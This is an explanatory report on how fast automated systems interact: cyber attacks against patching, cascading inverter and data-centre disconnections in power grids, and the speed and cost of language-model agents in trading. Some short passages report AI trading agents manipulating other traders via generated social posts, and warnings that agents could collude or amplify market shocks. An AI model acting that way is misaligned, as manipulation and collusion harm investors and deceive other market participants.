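| Campaign | AI agents steal thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Repair | A system in the AI Cyber Challenge submits a patch | 45 minutes |
| Repair | Organisations install patches on firewalls and similar equipment | 32 days |

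An automated attack can take much longer than a second and still outrun patching. If an organisation takes a month to install a patch, an attacker who takes two days is already much faster.

### The race to install patches

A patch protects the machines that have it but can reveal the flaw to anyone who wants to attack machines without it. The rival systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge could learn about flaws this way, and the attack system that Google found in 2026 relied on it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

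Suppose that half of the affected machines have the patch after 32 days, half of the remainder after another 32, and so on. The share still unprotected after T days is

2^(−T / 32).

If an exploit arrives after five days, 90% of machines are still unprotected, compared with 52% after 30 days. To reduce the five-day figure to 50%, organisations would have to install patches more than six times as fast. The calculation is optimistic for the equipment Verizon studied, because organisations left nearly half of the flaws in that equipment at least partly unrepaired during the year.

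Software makers cannot patch a zero-day until they learn of the flaw. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These counts include attackers whether or not they used AI, and better detection could explain part of the increase.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, show how the race works. AI had helped find flaws in the language, and patches for these two came out on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, according to Otto. Most did not work and were probably written by AI. Defenders still had to work out which ones were real, and it was not safe to delay patching until they had.

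Hurried patching can itself cause failures. On 17 November a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communications went offline. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, quote the agency as saying this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that the outage resulted from patching after the PHP alert, when some systems did "not come back up". If he was right, the agency was still dealing with the flaws 27 days after the patches came out.

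The NSA failure is the only one of that month's outages directly linked to flaws found by AI. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not involved. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as at exploiting them. The AI Cyber Challenge gives his claim some support, because the systems found more flaws than they repaired, but they still repaired four out of five. Defenders may face a larger disadvantage after the patch is written, because they have to protect every machine without breaking the programs that run on it, while an attacker needs an exploit to work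 on only some machines.

### Do automated attackers and defenders escalate?

Johnson suggested in 2013 that his group's market model might also help with cyber-attacks. Cyber conflict would resemble the machine ecology he described only if many automated attackers and defenders reacted to one another. One side's response might then trigger a stronger one from the other, and the clash might escalate before anyone could intervene.

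Slammer does not fit this description because it was a single program whose copies all followed the same rules, regardless of what defenders did. The copies competed for network capacity, which slowed the outbreak. This was more like an epidemic running out of people to infect than a market in which traders respond to each other's orders.

Two worms in August 2003 came closer to a conflict between programs. Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows, and a week later a worm called Welchia entered machines through the same flaw. Welchia tried to delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded some networks. Neither program adapted to the other. Whoever wrote Welchia did so over several days, in response to Blaster.

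Some attackers still compete for the same machines. Google's investigators found a script in the 2026 operation that erased rivals' webshells, small programs that attackers leave on a web server so they can return. This is competition for a shared resource, as in an ecology, but Otto does not describe any rival program responding. Attack programs have also become more adaptable. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions malicious software that queries a language model while it runs to avoid detection. The kind of escalating exchange that Johnson had in mind could arise if defences adapted too, but not from changes on one side alone.

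The Cyber Grand Challenge is the clearest case of automated systems repeatedly attacking and defending against one another. The systems had several minutes between rounds and lost a round of points each time they patched, so the rules discouraged constant retaliation. The contest also took place on an isolated network. Attackers on the internet face no such rules, and many can target the same organisation at once.

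The best evidence of a loop in real conflict comes from patching. Programs that search for flaws lead to more patches, each patch helps attackers' programs write an exploit, and the threat of exploits makes defenders install the next patch sooner. Attackers and defenders can both crowd because everyone responds to the same announcement. Hundreds of exploits appeared after the PHP patches, while organisations around the world had to install them at about the same time. But this loop runs over days or weeks, and people still decide when to release and install most patches.

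Installing patches automatically would shorten the loop but could also spread mistakes faster. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software, which many organisations had allowed to update itself. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, more than 100 times the number of Slammer infections researchers had counted. Even with no attacker involved, recovery took days at some organisations because staff had to restart and repair many machines by hand.

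## How do automatic controllers in power grids interact within a second?

Automatic controllers in a power grid can disturb one another because each reacts to a voltage and frequency that all the others affect. Solar farms or data centres with similar settings have also disconnected together, often within a fraction of a second. These failures are comparable to the CrowdStrike update, which did so much damage because millions of machines ran the same software.

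### Balance and inertia

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations must supply as much as customers use at every moment. When one fails, the others cannot instantly burn more fuel, so the missing energy comes at first from the spinning rotors of their turbines and generators, which slow down. The rotors turn in step with the alternating current, so its frequency also falls, from the nominal 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America. Inertia is the resistance of these heavy rotors to a change in speed.

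Engineers measure it as H, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the grid's full power. If a grid with nominal frequency f₀ suddenly loses a share p of its power, the frequency initially falls at

p × f₀ / (2H)

hertz per second. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy.

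When a 50-hertz grid loses 5% of its power, its frequency starts to fall by 0.31 hertz per second if H is 4, and twice as fast if H is 2. Automatic equipment in continental Europe starts to cut off customers at 49 hertz. If nothing responded, the frequency would reach that level in about 3.2 seconds when H is 4 and 1.6 seconds when H is 2. Other power stations need a few seconds to begin raising their output, so they might be too late to prevent the cutoffs when H is 2.

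Solar panels and batteries have no rotors, and electronics separate the rotors of most modern wind turbines from the grid's frequency. As these sources replace conventional power stations, the grid's inertia constant, H, falls, and automatic controls have less time to act.

### How an inverter keeps time with the grid

An inverter turns direct current into alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Most inverters are grid-following, which means they measure the voltage at their terminals and feed in current synchronized with it. To synchronize the current, software called a phase-locked loop compares the measured voltage wave with a predicted one many times per cycle and adjusts the prediction until the two match. The size of the adjustment gives an estimate of the grid's frequency. Another control loop then sets the current, and the whole process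 settles within a few cycles, or less than a tenth of a second.

A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave and lets the current vary. If the grid's frequency starts to fall, the grid's wave slips behind the inverter's, and more power immediately flows out of the inverter, much as it would from a generator with a spinning rotor. However, the inverter needs stored energy, usually in a battery, and it can carry only slightly more current than normal before its transistors overheat. Every grid needs some grid-forming inverters or conventional generators, because grid-following inverters must have a voltage to follow.

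### When many devices misread the same fault

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire, the Blue Cut fire, reached a group of high-voltage lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. Four of them made solar farms reduce their output. In the worst case, at 11:45 a.m., the grid lost 1,178 megawatts (MW) of solar power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the official investigation by NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, found that the solar farms had all stopped by themselves rather than being cut off by the fault.

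Protective equipment cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. But the fault distorted the voltage wave, and the phase-locked loops in one model of inverter measured a frequency below 57 hertz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. These inverters were set to shut down after 10 milliseconds below 57 hertz, which is less than one cycle. Their shutdown removed about 700 MW. About 450 MW more was lost because many inverters pause whenever the voltage is more than 10% away from normal. The paused inverters took about two minutes to return to full output.

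The 10-millisecond setting came from a misunderstanding of a NERC standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" next to 57 hertz. Manufacturers thought their inverters had to disconnect at that frequency. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a plant may disconnect there to protect its equipment but does not have to.

Manufacturers tested the explanation by playing recordings of the distorted wave into their inverters, and one model produced the same false reading. Its maker and the California grid operator then agreed to lengthen the delay before a low-frequency shutdown from 10 milliseconds to five seconds, which is longer than a person takes to press a button.

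Pausing was harder to fix. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could make 7,200 MW of inverters pause at once, six times the loss in the Blue Cut event. The investigators recommended that inverters return to full output within five seconds. At least one manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep working through a dip in voltage.

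Texas had a similar event near Odessa on 9 May 2021. According to NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*, solar farms up to 200 miles from the fault reduced their output by more than 1,100 MW in total. ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, attributes 389 MW of this to a default setting that made one manufacturer's inverters shut down if the voltage wave shifted by 10 degrees, or less than half a millisecond. NERC had already found this setting in several earlier events, but the manufacturer removed it from existing plants only when their owners asked.

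The grid lost 2,555 MW, including 1,711 MW of solar, after another fault near Odessa on 4 June 2022. The rest of the loss came from conventional power stations, so their equipment also had unsuitable settings. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more events in the western grid in 2024. In the largest, 28 solar and wind units lost 1,046 MW. Another affected batteries as well as other units.

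These events resemble crowding, although the devices did not have to respond to one another. An inverter with the 10-millisecond setting would have shut down in the Blue Cut event even if it had been the only inverter on the grid. The size of the loss depended mainly on how many owners had bought the same model and kept its default settings.

### When controllers push against one another

In other cases the devices do respond to one another. When a grid-following inverter changes its current, it also changes the voltage at its terminals. The effect is negligible in a strong grid, where large generators nearby hold the voltage steady. At the end of a long line it can be considerable, and neighbouring inverters react to it. If their corrections arrive slightly late, they can turn a small disturbance into a lasting oscillation.

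The Hawaiian island of Kauai had such an oscillation on 21 November 2021, after its largest generator failed while supplying about 60% of the island's power. Even with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially have fallen by 4.5 hertz per second, far too fast for an operator to respond. Battery plants raised their output quickly enough to keep the grid running, but it then oscillated 18 to 20 times a second for about a minute.

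Engineers traced the oscillation to the fast controls of the grid-following battery plants that had saved the grid. The remedy was to switch battery plants to grid-forming control. When the same generator failed again in 2023, the oscillation did not return. One repeat is limited evidence, but simulations of the island's grid gave the same result.

In September 2019, Australia's market operator limited five solar farms in a remote part of Victoria and New South Wales to half their output, because it had found through simulation that the loss of a nearby line could set off voltage oscillations. It lifted the limits in April 2020, after engineers changed the inverter settings.

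During an incident in Scotland in August 2021, the voltage swung about eight times a second. Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, includes it among many such cases around the world in the slides *Iberian blackout* and says that engineers do not yet understand them well. People can retune the controls afterwards, but they can't damp an oscillation this fast by hand. On Kauai, the oscillation would have gone through almost 20 cycles before someone who took one second to respond could act.

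### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel found a combination of several weaknesses in voltage control, oscillations and disconnecting power plants, rather than a single cause. It was the first European blackout that began with excessive voltage.

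Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers the voltage when it absorbs it. A power line produces a nearly constant amount, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so a line carrying half the current absorbs only a quarter as much. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

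Two oscillations occurred in the half hour before the collapse. One, at 0.63 hertz, began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, says the panel traced it to unstable inverter controls in southern Spain. The other, at about 0.2 hertz, was a well-known swing between distant parts of the European grid. Both were slow enough for operators to intervene by reducing exports to France and reconnecting ten lines. These steps damped the oscillations but also reduced the current on each line, which raised the voltage.

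The table combines the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the panel, with POWER Magazine's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and smaller ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect: 727 MW |
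| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect: 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each disconnection made the next one more likely. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. A plant that absorbed ten units at 100 MW would absorb five at 50 MW and none after it disconnected. The lines that had carried its output then absorbed less too. Both changes raised the voltage until it reached the limit at which another plant disconnected.

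Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, but the network was at only 417.9 when the Granada transformer disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The protection measured the voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. *The Iberian Blackout*, an academic analysis from 2025, also emphasises high voltage at the substations that collect power from wind and solar plants, and says transmission operators could not observe it. Operators who watched only the main network would have had little warning.

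Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the rest during the oscillations, when the voltage was briefly low. Reconnecting it required a decision and manual switching, and the collapse was over before they could finish.

Automatic defences were fast enough, but they addressed the falling frequency rather than the rising voltage. They cut off customers to bring demand back into line with supply. Bialek (2026) points out in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that this also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which tended to raise the voltage further. The frequency had fallen to 48 hertz by 12:33:21, according to EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry.

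UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research centre, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, so low inertia was not to blame. The panel does link inverters to the 0.63-hertz oscillation, the lack of voltage control and many of the disconnections, including those of small rooftop solar systems. But inverters can help control voltage by adjusting their reactive power, and Portugal required renewable plants to do this, while Spain did not. Several conventional power stations also fell short, meeting their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time.

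Parts of the sequence remain uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some owners had no fault recordings and that some clocks were too poorly synchronised to establish the order of events. US regulators had the same difficulty with exchange records after the 2010 crash.

Even so, the evidence for a chain reaction is much stronger here than for any of the mini flash crashes, because investigators know which equipment disconnected and how that affected the voltage. Each device could act in a fraction of a second, but the cascade lasted tens of seconds because the next device disconnected only after the voltage had risen far enough. The second of the three large losses came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later.

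### When data centres disconnect together

Data centres switch to their own batteries and generators when the grid's voltage looks abnormal. A sudden switch has the opposite effect to losing a power station. It leaves the grid with too much power, so the frequency rises, and the lines carry less current, so the voltage rises too.

In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW at once, which operators had not expected. According to the American Public Power Association's January 2025 summary of the official findings, the line's automatic equipment had repeatedly tried to restore it, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Many data centres counted the resulting voltage dips. After three within a minute, they moved to backup power and stayed there until someone switched them back by hand. NERC (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach.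 NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned that the risk would grow as companies built more data centres, and NERC (2026) announced a further review covering cryptocurrency mines.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, also in Virginia. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres disconnected 2,970 MW in response. The resulting rise in voltage led other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 MW. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports these figures from the utility Dominion's preliminary findings. They add up to more than the total of about 3,800 MW that Dominion also gives, so at least one of the figures is probably imprecise.

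Demand across PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, fell by 3.8%. If PJM had been a separate grid with an H of 4, its frequency would initially have risen by 0.28 hertz per second. The actual rise was slower because PJM is connected to a much larger grid covering most of eastern North America. That connection did less to limit the voltage, which must be controlled locally. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

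According to POWER Magazine, so many data centres disconnect together because their designs are copied, and their owners choose sensitive settings because switching to a battery costs almost nothing, while an interruption to their computers is very expensive. Each owner's choice is sensible, as it was for the traders who withdrew during the 2010 crash, but together the owners' choices put the grid at risk. NERC counted two data centre disconnections of more than 1,000 MW in 2025, and many smaller ones.

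US regulators had ordered mandatory standards only six days before the July 2026 event (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC has until 31 December to submit the first set, but requirements for data centres to stay connected through short disturbances are not due until 2027. PJM first announced its own proposals in September (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*). PJM and NERC sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

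Data centres can also disturb a grid while they stay connected. When a large AI model is being trained, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls. Meta noticed swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3, released in 2024. Such swings could in principle strengthen one of a grid's natural oscillations, such as the 0.2-hertz swing across Europe, if they had the same frequency. The large losses in Virginia were all disconnections, not swings of this kind.

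### How grids differ from markets

Grid controllers share a network and react to one another within milliseconds, so they form a machine ecology in the broad sense. But they do not compete, because an inverter gains nothing when its neighbour disconnects and does not select its strategy based on what has recently worked. Crowding in a grid comes from common suppliers, copied designs and default settings. Engineers can often remove it by changing a setting, and no rival program will adapt to get around the change.

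Engineers can also reproduce grid failures far more easily than financial regulators can reproduce market failures. Grid standards are public, the network's physics is well understood, and manufacturers can play a recorded fault into a real inverter. Nobody can replay the Goldman Sachs drop to the programs involved. However, manufacturers usually keep their control software secret, and a plant's settings may differ from those simulated, as some did in Spain. Bialek argues that engineers understand single inverters well but still do not fully understand how thousands of them behave together.

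Standards have removed some known faults, but slowly. In 2019, three years after the Blue Cut fire, PJM approved voluntary guidelines for keeping wind and solar plants connected through disturbances. A mandatory US standard followed only in 2025. The 2024 events in the western grid show that correcting a rule does not correct equipment already installed. Much of this is now happening again with data centres.

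A fast response can also make a grid more stable. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 2 seconds loses 5% of its power, and other power stations replace it steadily over ten seconds. The frequency would drop by 3.1 hertz, far enough to cut off many customers. Doubling the inertia would halve the drop to 1.6 hertz. Batteries that replaced all the missing power after 0.2 seconds would limit it to about 0.13 hertz, even without the extra inertia.

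Real batteries have responded this quickly. In December 2017, the new Hornsdale battery in South Australia began supplying power within a fraction of a second after a coal-fired unit in Victoria failed. It supplied only about 7 of the missing 560 MW, so it made little difference to the outcome. The batteries on Kauai are better evidence because they replaced most of the island's supply, although they also caused the oscillation.

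A fast controller needs enough time to measure the grid correctly. The Blue Cut inverters acted on only 10 milliseconds of a distorted wave, but a battery that waited five seconds would miss most of the fall in frequency. Measuring over five or six cycles takes about a tenth of a second, which is long enough to filter out most brief distortions. In the example with H at 2, the frequency would fall by only 0.06 hertz in that time.

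## Will language-model agents interact at machine speed?

Language-model agents are much slower than inverters or trading programs. A typical step, in which the model chooses an action and a software tool carries it out, takes more than a second, which is longer than a person needs to press a button. But agents read and write far faster than people, thousands of them can act at once, and they can write conventional programs that act in microseconds.

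### Where an agent's time goes

The time for one step is roughly

T = d + q + P/u + n/v + s.

Here d is the network delay and q is the wait for a free chip. The model reads P tokens of input at u tokens a second, then writes n tokens at v tokens a second. The agent's tools, such as a web search or a payment system, take s seconds. The first three terms add up to the wait for the first token.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tokens at 20,000 tokens per second, writes 200 tokens and calls one tool. The table shows how many seconds this takes at two writing speeds, with and without 5,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer.

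| Part of the step | 100 tokens a second | 2,000 tokens a second | 100 a second, with reasoning | 2,000 a second, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Waiting for a chip | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Writing | 2.00 | 0.10 | 52.00 | 2.60 |
| Tool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 3.15 | 1.25 | 53.15 | 3.75 |

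In a step without reasoning, writing 20 times as fast makes the step only 2.5 times as fast, because the other parts still take 1.15 seconds. A service can shorten this time by storing its work on text the model has already read. If 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens are unchanged since the last step, reading takes 0.05 seconds and the fast step takes 0.8 seconds. But if the tool runs software tests for five minutes, the writing speed hardly matters.

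Large general-purpose models commonly generate 50 to 200 tokens a second for each user. Specialised chips run models much faster. In 2025 the chip company Cerebras ran an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, at about 3,000 tokens a second. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip that ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at about 17,000 tokens a second. Newer services may be faster.

Memory explains much of the gap. To write a token, an ordinary chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory, unless the model uses only some of its parts for each token. A chip that reads W bytes a second can therefore run a model of M bytes at no more than

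v = W / M

tokens a second, if it writes one token at a time. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which allows 48 tokens a second for a 70-gigabyte model and about 480 for a 7-gigabyte one. Several chips can share the work. Cerebras instead keeps the model in memory on the chip itself, and Taalas builds it into the circuits.

Even a language model that generates 17,000 tokens a second takes 59 microseconds to produce one token. The most common races between trading programs on the London Stock Exchange last 5 to 10 microseconds, so a language model cannot win one by deciding what to do after the race has started.

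The agent would be slower than a person in a test with one signal and one button, but faster in longer tasks, such as one that begins with reading a contract. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 5.5 tokens a second, so even an ordinary model writes 18 times as fast as a person can read. The 10,000 tokens that the agent reads in half a second would take a person half an hour.

### One agent and a thousand

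A population of agents can act far faster than humans can, even when no single agent is especially fast. If 1,000 agents each act once every two seconds, together they take 500 actions a second. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action could check less than six seconds of this activity in an eight-hour day.

But a high rate does not by itself mean fast interaction. If the 1,000 agents are answering unrelated customers, they are working separately, more like a large office than a machine ecology. At two seconds a step, a chain of ten responses takes 20 seconds, which is long enough for someone to press a stop button but probably not to work out what is wrong.

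Agents can also cause a fast event without a chain. Suppose 1,000 agents read the same announcement and each sends an order. If their delays are normally distributed, with a mean of two seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, about 680 orders arrive within the same 0.4-second window, roughly the length of the Goldman Sachs drop. The same agents would be poor at correcting the resulting price. By the rule for delayed feedback, an agent with a two-second delay can safely correct a wrong price only half as strongly as a person who takes one second.

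Real populations of agents have been much less active than their size suggests. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had about 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them. The site instructed agents to check it about every four hours, which would have meant about 100 visits a second if all had complied.

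Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments made by 55,932 agents on Moltbook over 14 days, or about one message every two seconds for the whole site. Li classified only 15% of active agents as running by themselves, based on how regularly they posted. Some of the slow pace therefore came from people, so Moltbook is weak evidence about what agents would do if their owners left them alone.

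### Ways to become faster

Smaller models are the most direct route. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, describes distillation, which compresses a large model into a smaller, faster one that retains much of its accuracy. The survey also describes cascades, in which a fast process handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to slower reasoning. If the fast process takes 0.1 seconds, the slow one takes five and the cascade passes on 2% of decisions, the average delay is

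0.1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.2 seconds.

A cascade's weakness is that difficult decisions cluster. If a market crash makes half of all decisions difficult, the average delay rises to 2.6 seconds just as prices are moving fastest. Designers could have the fast process make the difficult decisions too, but those are the ones it is least suited to.

For trading, a more promising approach is for models to write or adjust conventional programs. A model can spend an hour on code that then runs in microseconds. This would not necessarily make interactions within a crash faster, because trading programs are already fast. It would speed up the slower changes to programs between crashes, which have depended largely on people rewriting software. If many firms used the same model to write code, their programs could also become more alike, increasing crowding.

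Even with faster programming, the time needed to collect enough data to test a strategy would limit this evolution. By Farmer and Skouras's formula, traders would still need four years of data to trust a good ordinary strategy, but only about two weeks of data to trust one with a Sharpe ratio of 10. Automated programming should therefore matter most for the strategies that already trade fastest.

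A conventional program can also use a language model for the slower parts of a plan. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulation in which a trading program learned by trial and error while a language model wrote posts for it on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate another trader that relied on the mood of the feed, and increased its own profit by about 50%.

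### What keeps agents slow

Longer reasoning often improves answers to hard problems, so developers may use faster chips to let agents reason more instead of reply sooner. In the table, an agent that reasons at 2,000 tokens a second takes longer than one that answers directly at 100 tokens a second. *Agentic Trading* concludes that multi-step reasoning improves decisions but is too slow for high-frequency trading.

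Cost limits large populations of agents. At illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, each step without reasoning costs 1.1 cents. A population taking 500 such steps a second would cost about $475,000 a day. Cheaper models and stored input would reduce the bill, but a firm would still need a reason to run so many agents continuously.

Approval by a person can take longer than everything else in the step. If someone needs 30 seconds to approve an action, the direct answers in the table take 33 and 31 seconds, and the faster chip makes almost no difference. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gives shopping as an example. Consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, and people still carried out the transactions, but companies were working to automate those too.

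Rules can also slow down language models that act by writing conventional programs. EU trading rules require someone designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. A model that rewrote its firm's algorithm every hour would need that person's approval every hour, unless the changes were too minor to count as substantial.

A Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026 suggests that most financial firms still limit what agents can do. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% reported broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how many agents each firm runs or how fast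 the agents act.

### How much is speed worth?

Responding faster than competitors can be valuable even when every agent is slow. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with several and paid for one of the offers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

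If that advantage made the first of three equally good offers 10 to 30 times as likely to win as each of the others, it would win 83 to 94% of the time, instead of a third. Only the order of arrival matters in such a market. A business agent that took 2.99 seconds would beat one that took three, so sellers would have a reason to pay for faster models even if customers gained nothing from the extra speed. Skouras made the same distinction between relative and absolute speed in financial markets.

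The customers and businesses were artificial, and newer models may compare offers more carefully. A customer's agent could also remove the bias fairly easily by collecting offers for ten seconds and then comparing them in random order.

Absolute speed matters when the situation changes while an agent is thinking. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models in a simulation of high-frequency trading and in Street Fighter, a fighting game. Larger models tended to choose better actions but responded more slowly. Using a smaller model or storing the model's numbers less precisely could shorten the delay. The paper's method adjusted the balance between speed and decision quality for each task, which raised the win rate in the game by up to 80% and the daily trading return by up to 26.5%.

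Those are the best cases, and the term "high-frequency" overstates the speed of the trading. On one H100, a 7-gigabyte model takes about two milliseconds to generate one token, which is at least 200 times as long as a typical trading race in London. The experiment is better evidence about situations that change within seconds than about high-frequency trading.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), games such as Snake continued while a model was still reasoning. Models that had to react immediately planned badly, while models that planned at length acted on positions that had since changed. An agent that ran a quick process and a planning process at the same time did better than both as the games became harder and the time to act became shorter.

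A simple calculation shows when a slower answer is worth waiting for. Suppose a fast model takes 0.2 seconds and is right 55% of the time, and a slow one takes two seconds and is right 65% of the time. A right decision earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1, so their average gains are 10 and 30 cents if the opportunity is still there. If half of all opportunities disappear every h seconds, the slow model earns more when

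0.30 × 2^(−2/h) > 0.10 × 2^(−0.2/h),

or when h is greater than about 1.1 seconds. Neither model could have exploited the price differences between Chicago and New York in 2011, which had a median duration of seven milliseconds. Language models are better suited to opportunities that last for seconds, hours or days.

Trading with real money has so far matched this expectation. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade crypto futures. They made a decision every two or three minutes, and four of the six lost money.

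### Speed or similarity?

Recent official warnings about AI trading agents are more often about similar behavior than about speed. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, although this could change quickly. She warned that agents might "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" and amplify volatility when markets were already under stress. She mentioned speed only as a general feature of a more automated financial system.

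Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has put more weight on what agents might learn to do. He said in 2024 that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

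Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. None of these outcomes requires an agent to be faster than a person, and human traders have colluded for months by telephone.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026), an article on research at the Wharton business school, reports that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. A speculator can exploit these investors by starting a price rise and selling to them when they buy. The speed of the scheme depends on how quickly they react, which could take days.

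Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial-sector surveillance, writes in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, and that this enlarges price swings when many models respond to similar signals. He expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information".

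Trading that is "much faster" can still be very slow compared with a flash crash. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while comparable actively managed funds took more than a year. People have ample time to respond at either pace. Adrian's point about parallel reactions is stronger, because 1,000 slow agents can send most of their orders within half a second if the same news triggers them.

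Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment also considered how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, and how they might move deposits and investments sooner, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. The relevant time here is hours or days. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023 without using agents, and software that moved savings automatically could shorten such a run to minutes.

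Researchers often separate the risk of speed from the risk of AI systems behaving alike. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) groups speed with AI systems' objectives and puts "monoculture", the use of similar systems throughout a market, in a different category. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) does not include speed among its three main channels, which are predictions that change the market they predict, herding among algorithms and people's dependence on AI. The Bank of England's Project Logos simulations, in which language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market, also focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

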